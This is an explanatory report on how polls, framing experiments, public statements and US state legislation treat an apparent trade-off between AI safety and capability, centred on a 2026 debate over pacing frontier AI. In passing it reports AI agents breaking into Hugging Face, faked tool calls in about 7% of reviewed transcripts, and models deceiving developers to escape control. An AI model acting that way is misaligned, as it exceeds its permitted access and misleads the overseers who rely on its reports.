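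Opinion on AI itself moved even more. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A poll that offered only the two extremes would suggest that most Americans want to stop AI progress, although most prefer to let it continue under rules.

A middle option can also be the most popular one. The institute gave voters three choices on the preemption of state AI laws. Barring states from regulating AI got 16%, letting them set their own rules indefinitely got 20%, and letting them regulate until Congress acts got 50%. A poll with only the first two choices would have left out the option that half the voters preferred.

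The same difficulty arises when a pollster asks people to choose between safety rules and faster AI. Respondents can't ask for rules that slow AI only a little, or for the better-designed filter in the invented example, so their answers make the public look more divided between the two goals than it may be.

### Messages about an arms race

The polls so far either ask everyone the same question or ask about different policies. To measure the effect of framing, researchers must give randomly assigned groups different messages and then ask them all the same question. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) did this with messages about military AI.

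All their respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- An article quoting a senior US security official argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.

- An article quoting Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.

- An article quoting Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

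Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who favoured investment were about as likely as others to favour cooperation. If most people had seen the policies as opposites, the correlation would have been strongly negative. A tendency to agree with survey statements might hide part of the conflict, but it is unlikely to hide a strong one.

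Only the article quoting Musk, which warned about the race, had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to treat the two policies as mutually exclusive. This is a direct example of a message making people see two goals as opposed. The argument for staying ahead of China had no measurable effect on either answer.

The result is fragile, however. Hawking's warning was much the same as Musk's but had little effect, so the result may have depended on the speaker, details of the wording, or chance. The experiment also can't show what the race frame does by itself, because every respondent read that an arms race was beginning, including those who read no article. Finally, the race was military, and people may see much less conflict between safety and a better chatbot than between cooperation and better weapons.

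### Articles about benefits and risks

Brief messages have usually changed opinion on AI very little. In 2023 YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question came without arguments, 61% when it included the case for a pause, and 60% when it included both sides. In an earlier experiment with single-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% after a hopeful sentence, and 55% after one that mentioned the possible end of humanity.

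Longer texts have had larger effects. A May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans used invented news articles of just over 400 words. One group read about AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education, another read about its dangers in the same areas, and a third read only a short definition of AI. The benefits article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the dangers article lowered them by 0.8 points.

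The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.2 points. The benefits article made readers more hopeful about AI but did not significantly lower their support for regulation. If they had thought of regulation and progress as opposites, their support should have fallen.

The comparison with the third group is imperfect because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The third group had no article to skip, so it may have kept more hasty respondents. Participants who read an article also saw only one side and answered straight afterwards, whereas in ordinary life they would hear both sides, perhaps weeks before anyone asked for their opinion.

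Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI can save energy, others that its energy use rivals that of whole nations, and a control group read neither. All then answered on scales from −100 to 100:

| Message | Change in belief that AI helps the environment | Change in support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies |
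|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 |

Policy opinions moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs. According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the fall of 4.2 points was not statistically significant, even on the lenient one-sided test the researchers had planned. The fall was significant on that test when the message was attributed to news media (6 points), but not when it was attributed to a scientist. Average support in the control group was 42, so people still wanted stricter rules even after the favourable news. By contrast, the positive messages raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, probably because they described that kind of technology.

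Environmental rules are only loosely related to AI safety, but both experiments suggest that alarm about AI increases support for regulating it and that enthusiasm for AI does not easily turn into opposition to regulation.

Many of these messages also gave people new information, or at least new claims, as well as changing the emphasis. Someone who learns that AI uses as much electricity as a country may reasonably want different policies as a result. The experiments can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of emphasis alone.

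### Experiments on legislators

The legislators who write AI laws might respond to framing differently from voters. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* on almost every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. In late 2021, working with a think tank, they sent each legislator one of six emails at random, with an invitation to an online seminar on AI. Some emails told a story, and others offered expert information. Some presented AI as an economic and geopolitical issue, including the growing competition with China, and others as a social and ethical issue, including the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. A control group received only basic details about the think tank.

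Compared with the control group, American legislators were 28% more likely to click on a link or sign up when given expert information, and 34% more likely when given a story. The economic version, about competition, did as well at the time as the ethical version, about harm. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true in both parties.

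This is the only experiment on legislators here, and it measured attention. A legislator may click on a story about China to argue with it, or an assistant may do the clicking. The experiment didn't test whether either frame changed votes or views on regulation. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had had to take a position on AI. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* later surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states to study how partisanship takes hold on new issues such as AI. That study included no experiment, so it can't isolate the effect of a frame.

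### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people hear about a trade-off between safety and capability, which would be the most direct way to test whether talk of a trade-off creates the conflict that people perceive. YouGov's test came closest. One group read arguments against a pause and another read no arguments, and support differed by two points. But a pause is by definition a loss of speed, so respondents probably recognized the trade-off without being told. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) describes a trial registered in June 2026 that will show 1,500 people a video about technology either replacing workers or helping them, and measure their support for AI regulation. It has no results yet.

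The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers would describe one safety rule, such as mandatory testing before release, to three randomly assigned groups. The first would read only the description. The second would also read that the rule might slow AI development, and the third would also read that developers could comply without slowing down. Participants in all three groups would then say whether they supported the rule and how many months of delay they expected from it.

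The last question matters most. If the second group expected a longer delay than the first and supported the rule less, mentioning a trade-off would have changed both what people believe and what they want. If it expected a longer delay but supported the rule just as much, people would be willing to accept a delay they had not considered before. If even the first group expected a long delay, the belief in a conflict would not depend on the survey's wording, although people could still have picked it up from politicians or the news.

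Such a study would need more people than most of the polls above. If support for the rule were about 70%, a good chance of detecting a five-point difference would require roughly 1,400 people in each group, or about 4,200 in all. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more than three times that many.

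## How companies, officials and campaigners describe the trade-off

People who expect safety rules to slow AI down may have got the idea from executives, politicians or campaigners. In September 2026, they argued about it in public for weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. Most of their statements were about competition between companies or between countries. Few of them discussed whether safety training makes an individual model less capable. Their statements are better evidence of what each speaker wants rivals and governments to do than of how much safety measures slow AI development or make models less capable.

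### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

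Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the employees who signed the letter were asking for preparation, not for a slowdown now. This let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also reported that they wanted the means to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". But Gold, reporting for CNN, began by saying that they had urged the government to slow AI development. This difference matters to the trade-off between safety and capability because developing the tools to slow AI would take little away from capability, while using them might take away a lot.

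OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms. According to Mowshowitz, the company said that AI might "at some point in the future" advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and within seven weeks he was saying so without the "may".

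### Those who see a conflict and want to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also thinks that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage.

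Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both. He argues that if developers spent an extra year or two learning from them before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

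Under his plan, each developer would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. The commercial claim is consistent with the race models, in which a firm loses little ground if its rivals slow down equally. The claim about the American lead is harder to defend because, by his own later estimate, American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they delayed their work by a year or two and China did not, they would probably lose their lead.

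His answer is to slow China down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. These measures might preserve the American lead, particularly if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. But they would do so partly by reducing Chinese capability, so a conflict remains for China.

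Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

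David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier AI. In his view, no pace of development is currently safe, so evaluators and speed limits would not solve the problem. Such a moratorium would also postpone AI's medical benefits indefinitely. Amodei takes that delay seriously, and mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

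Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. The next day Altman added that developers need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei thinks some coordination does need government support, since antitrust law can prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Altman's only specific commitment in these posts was to match Anthropic on access for evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but they slow it down only if it stops to fix a problem they find.

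In his November essay, Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off if the practices that rivals copy are inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the safety argument for staying in front.

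### Those who see a conflict and want to press on

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that its supporters were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. If the disasters won't happen, there is little reason to slow down, even without a race. But winning might not help if he is wrong about them, because an American company could cause one.

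Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, said that developers were free to slow down but that their competitors, including America's adversaries, would not. He concluded that slowing down would achieve nothing. The employees had said much the same about competitive pressure, but they concluded that governments should make it possible to slow down together.

Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said in the summer that a licensing agency would put "sand in the gears" of AI and that holding back the best tools for several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. Yet according to the same interview, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #176 Part 2*, the White House was using emergency powers to delay the most advanced models. Officials who want to press on with AI development evidently accept some delays, and Krishnan objected mainly to a formal permit system.

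Cornyn fears that a slowdown would let China catch up, but Observer reports that China sees the American executives' calls for one as a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the aim as preserving Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

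Each fear would be reasonable under a different arrangement. A slowdown that bound only American developers would help China, and one that came with tighter chip controls could hold China back. Amodei proposes pacing and chip controls together, so the Chinese suspicion has some basis in his text. The *Global Times* was objecting to American control over the pace. This does not imply opposition to safety rules in general, since China already requires security assessments for certain AI services.

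### Those who trust companies or engineers to provide safety

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown because, he said, companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same, because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". His example shows that safety work took time even at Meta, but he argues that companies will accept such delays in their own interest. That is plausible for an agent that might embarrass Meta in front of its customers, but less so for a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

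Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also leaves the decision to each company. He says developers should slow down if they think their own systems are becoming uncontrollable, but that "America is able to lead and to do it safely". The week before Amodei's essay, he accused AI companies of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. The attack on Hugging Face was real, though companies may well profit from alarm. Nvidia was buying Hugging Face when he spoke.

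David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, trusts the companies less but reaches a similar conclusion. He told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it, and that demanding particular regulations first would look like blackmail. This is a fair challenge to any company that says AI is too dangerous and keeps building it. But Sacks does not address the companies' reason for wanting government help. A company that stops alone may lose its place to another, and a private agreement to stop may break antitrust law and would be hard to enforce.

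Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation recommends engineering research on testing, containment and monitoring, and argues that the case for slowing AI development exaggerates the danger. After an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, a senior colleague put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. Castro says there is no empirical basis for any such number. He argues that for this to happen, an AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire harmful goals, gain autonomy and resources, escape human detection, and overcome every remaining obstacle.

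An outcome that depends on a long chain of conditions is not necessarily unlikely. If each of the five steps had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 8%. At 90% per step, it would be 59%. The steps are also related, since a vastly more capable system would probably be better at avoiding detection. Nobody has measured these probabilities, as Castro rightly says, so a low estimate is as hard to justify as a high one.

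GPT-2 is a better precedent for sceptics. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of this language model for fear that people would use it for spam and propaganda. The company released the full model about nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode suggests that developers can overestimate a danger, though GPT-2 could not operate other software or break into computers.

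### Those who say that safety helps adoption

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators and the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right". He also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster across countries and companies. These positions are compatible, since a company could spend two years finding uses for today's models while developers took longer to build the next ones.

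*Observer*'s opinion piece explains how safety could help adoption. Large organisations used to wait for software to become "enterprise grade", meaning tested and hardened enough for important work. If AI models went through the same process, more businesses might trust them. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", applies the idea to progress as a whole. The argument works best for faults that customers can detect, and the *Observer* piece accepts that businesses cannot deal with every risk themselves.

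### What each speaker would gain

| Speaker | Position | What the speaker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman | Slow down together | Their closest rivals would slow down too |
| Krueger | Stop frontier development | No obvious commercial gain, though his field of research might receive more money |
| Trump | Stay ahead of China | Credit for American leadership, with few new duties for companies |
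| Chinese critics | Reject an American-led slowdown | Chinese developers could keep catching up |
| Zuckerberg | Let each company decide | Meta could keep trying to catch up with the leaders |
| Jensen Huang | Let each company decide | Developers would keep buying Nvidia's chips |
| Nadella | Pace alignment work but spread AI widely | Microsoft's customers would depend less on any one developer |

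Several critics think the first row explains Amodei's whole proposal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers "a cartel by any other name" for asking to bend competition rules. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but notes that he was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public.

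These interests are a reason to check a speaker's claims, but they don't prove the claims wrong. A company can also gain from one kind of regulation and lose from another. Common rules could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, but a limit on the most advanced models would restrict those two companies first and give Meta time to catch up.

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argues that the safety movement is making AI less safe, because restricting research to a few companies would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its harmful uses. Wider access would also help attackers, so the argument depends on defenders gaining more.

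### One slogan for opposite policies

People who disagree about almost every AI law use the phrase "false choice", or something close to it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) backs AI start-ups and wants Congress to take over the regulation of AI development from the states. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm complains that Washington presents AI policy as "a series of false choices", including one between innovation and safety. It published the roadmap during a fight over state AI laws, in which nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter defending their right to regulate, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

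Under the firm's proposal, developers of powerful models would disclose each model's maker, release date, training data period, intended uses, languages and terms of service. These disclosures wouldn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A government office might test for that and for the ability to evade human control, but the proposal doesn't require developers to delay a model that has either ability. It avoids most of the conflict between safety and speed by leaving out the measures most likely to cause delay.

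The firm does see a conflict in rules it opposes. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that differing state laws could cripple start-ups and "hinder American efforts to compete" with other countries. *The Precautionary Empire*, also from a16z, accuses many advocacy groups of using fear to shape laws in ways that protect established companies. These claims can all be true, because a short federal disclosure form and 50 different state laws would not cost a start-up the same amount.

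Castro promises safer AI without slower progress. That requires safety research to be ready before the models that need it. Bengio and Privitera described their plan in similar terms, but it included licences, which could stop some companies from training the most powerful models. Readers therefore learn little about a policy from this slogan until its supporters explain what happens to a developer whose model fails a test.

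Ball wants the United States to win the AI race but doubts that leaving companies alone will work for models as capable as Mythos. He also rejects a licensing agency, because he thinks the risks are too varied for one body to handle and the agency would hold too much power. He would instead have private organisations verify developers' safety claims. He is arguing about which safeguard interferes least, which is compatible with safety and speed sometimes conflicting.

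### How the race frame spread

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI well. If the description led countries to start racing, they might also neglect safety or come into conflict. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project for everyone's benefit.

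American companies were already using competition with China as an argument against regulation. In April 2018 photographers captured Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that this would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that the industry had used the supposed arms race to resist regulation and seek public support. Andreessen Horowitz later used the argument against state laws, Vice President JD Vance used it at the 2025 summit in Paris, and Trump used it against Amodei.

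The rivalry is real, and many supporters of a slowdown agree that it is. The employees' letter says that countries are under pressure not to slow down, and Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But the rivalry does not show that every safety rule would make the United States lose the race. A rule that delayed American models by two weeks would use up only a small part of their lead. Export controls could offset some of the delay, as Amodei proposes, and a deal with China could remove the disadvantage.

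In *Mainframes* (2020), Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured how often such frames appeared in more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. The number of articles that described AI development as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI shrank. Campaigners could therefore cite the same study to claim either that race talk was spreading or that it was fading.

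Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) classified the topics and frames of articles about AI in five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Journalists wrote about AI's benefits more often than its risks, but described the risks more specifically. The study predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the arguments of 2026.

Counting frames also can't show how they affect people. A senator might oppose an AI law because of speeches about China, or might already oppose it and mention China because voters respond to it, and the record would contain the same words either way. Only experiments can separate these possibilities, and the few on AI have found mostly small effects on opinions about policy. Word counts can also miss an article's position, since one that criticises talk of an AI race may use the word "race" as often as one that encourages it.

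### How far the two camps have polarized

By late September each side was accusing the other of running a paid campaign. After Coxon's resignation, social media users claimed that people who warned about AI were part of a scheme to promote left-wing politics or protect OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying these attacks for their own reasons. He concedes that many groups warning about AI are also well funded.

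In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz interprets the attacks as an attempt at negative polarization, in which people reject an idea because they dislike its supporters. The attacks mainly target effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir called the strand of AI safety influenced by the movement "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age". Someone who accepts that label may never consider what a particular safety test would cost. Political parties could deepen the division. Barack Obama has urged Democrats to put AI regulation at the centre of their agenda, although polls so far have found that Republican and Democratic voters hold fairly similar views on the subject.

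The speakers' proposals are less polarized than their language. Amodei, Altman and Nadella all support independent evaluation of powerful models. So does Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, who strongly opposes giving the leading companies control over AI. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that safety would not "be solved behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs", yet his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is wary of imposing a slowdown on everyone but wants enforceable standards and outside tests. This is some evidence for what Bengio and Privitera called false polarization, in which people overestimate how much they disagree.

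However, the agreement may break down over the details. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, says that the companies must not know their evaluators or write the rules. Karpf objects that the supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who could order a company to stop training would slow it down far more than one who could only publish a report.

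## Negotiations over AI law in the United States

An evaluator can order a company to stop training only if a law gives the evaluator that power. American legislators have argued since 2024 about how much of this power to create. Their bills are evidence about firms and national policy, and about whether the dispute was really over safety versus capability or over who should pay for safety and who should decide.

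Much of the bargaining took place in private. The public record consists mainly of bills and the letters that companies and campaigners wrote to influence them, so it shows what people were willing to say they wanted. A few famous bills also can't represent all AI legislation. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the trade group CCIA, quoted in Broadband Breakfast.

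### California's first attempt

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

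The ban on risky releases could have delayed developers or limited their models' capability, since they would have had to hold back any model that failed the test. But the companies objected to much more than this. ThePrint reports that Meta thought the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, while OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and complained of legal uncertainty. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature, said it duplicated federal work, and warned that it would stifle progress. OpenAI's complaint and part of the Chamber's were about which government should write the rules.

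In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected to three types of provision that it considered separate from the bill's "safety core", including broad powers to act against a developer before its model had harmed anyone. Legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. Under the version they passed, the state attorney general could seek the largest penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but could still ask a court to stop other violations.

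These changes moved Anthropic from conditional support to cautious approval. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The amended bill still required developers to take precautions, so Anthropic's disagreement with the legislators was at least partly about enforcement. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

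Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

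### What changed in the second bill

A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The database AGORA reproduces the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must have one before training and publish an edited copy | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
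| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Liability | Up to 10% of the cost of training computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | None, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
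| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop training and every copy they control | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | New protections for all employees, and for contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | New protections only for employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |

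Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both co-sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature. They evidently preferred a weaker law to another veto.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto only partly explain why he signed the second bill, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it leaves out the smaller models that he had said might be equally dangerous. The lighter duties probably mattered more to him than coverage did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the veto led to an expert working group, whose report recommended whistleblower protections among other practices. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and the report may also have persuaded him that SB 53 met that standard.

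SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models was probably the clause most likely to slow developers down, and SB 53 has no equivalent. Removing the shutdown requirement would have made much less difference to developers. Critics called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, in which a company lets anyone download its model. The final version of SB 1047 had already partly addressed this objection by applying the requirement only to copies that the developer controlled.

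The penalties determine who pays for an accident and how much a company gains by ignoring its own safety plan. For a model trained with $1 billion worth of computing, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. In an earlier example, delaying a release by one month cost a large developer about $1.1 billion, so the developer could save money under either bill by breaking its plan and paying the penalty. SB 1047 would have deterred it mainly through damages and court orders, while SB 53 relies heavily on bad publicity.

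The definition of an incident changed more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the deadline for reporting one. SB 1047 covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that description well. SB 53 mostly covers events that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage, and the attack did neither.

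SB 53 might still cover the attack through a clause on models that deceive their developers to escape control. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that outside reviewers found faked tool calls (commands to other software) in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the clause also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies. No reporting deadline would have brought an immediate report because, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

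Safety campaigners also gained from the second bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. That duty is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally. Companies that wanted uniform rules gained too, because the state may let them meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and SB 53 overrides new city and county rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. These provisions simplify compliance without removing the safeguard, so they could be what negotiation researchers call an integrative trade, but the public record does not show who asked for them or what those who asked for them offered in return.

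### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York legislators kept more of SB 1047 in their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act than California legislators did in SB 53. The version they sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required incident reports within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it lacked SB 53's public transparency reports and whistleblower protections. Legislators in the two states borrowed from the same vetoed bill but wrote different requirements, which suggests that industry did not face one fixed set of safety rules to accept or refuse. Hochul could still negotiate changes before signing. By June 2026, both New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws. The Illinois bill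 was SB 315.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a similar law. His House Bill 286 used the 10^26 threshold and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required operators of large chatbots that minors were likely to reach to have a child protection plan, and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

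On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill, which it called "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it, which is compatible with its dying there, and that Fiefia will try again in the coming session.

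The administration called the bill unfixable, which suggests that it did not want states to regulate frontier developers at all. If it had objected mainly to the cost of a particular duty, it could have asked for changes, as Anthropic did in California. However, the published sentence gives no reasons, and other officials may have explained more in private. The clash did little to hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters in one district's primary weigh many issues besides AI.

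### Attempts to override state laws

The White House letter was part of a longer campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Its supporters first tried to block state laws without replacing them with comparable federal safeguards. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. This does not mean that 99 senators put safety ahead of capability. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen as saying that social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals had joined Democrats and Republicans in opposition. Some of these opponents were defending children or states' rights and may have had no view on frontier AI.

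Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

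Pressure of this kind can work without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's broad 2024 AI law in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators might have weakened the law even without the lawsuits.

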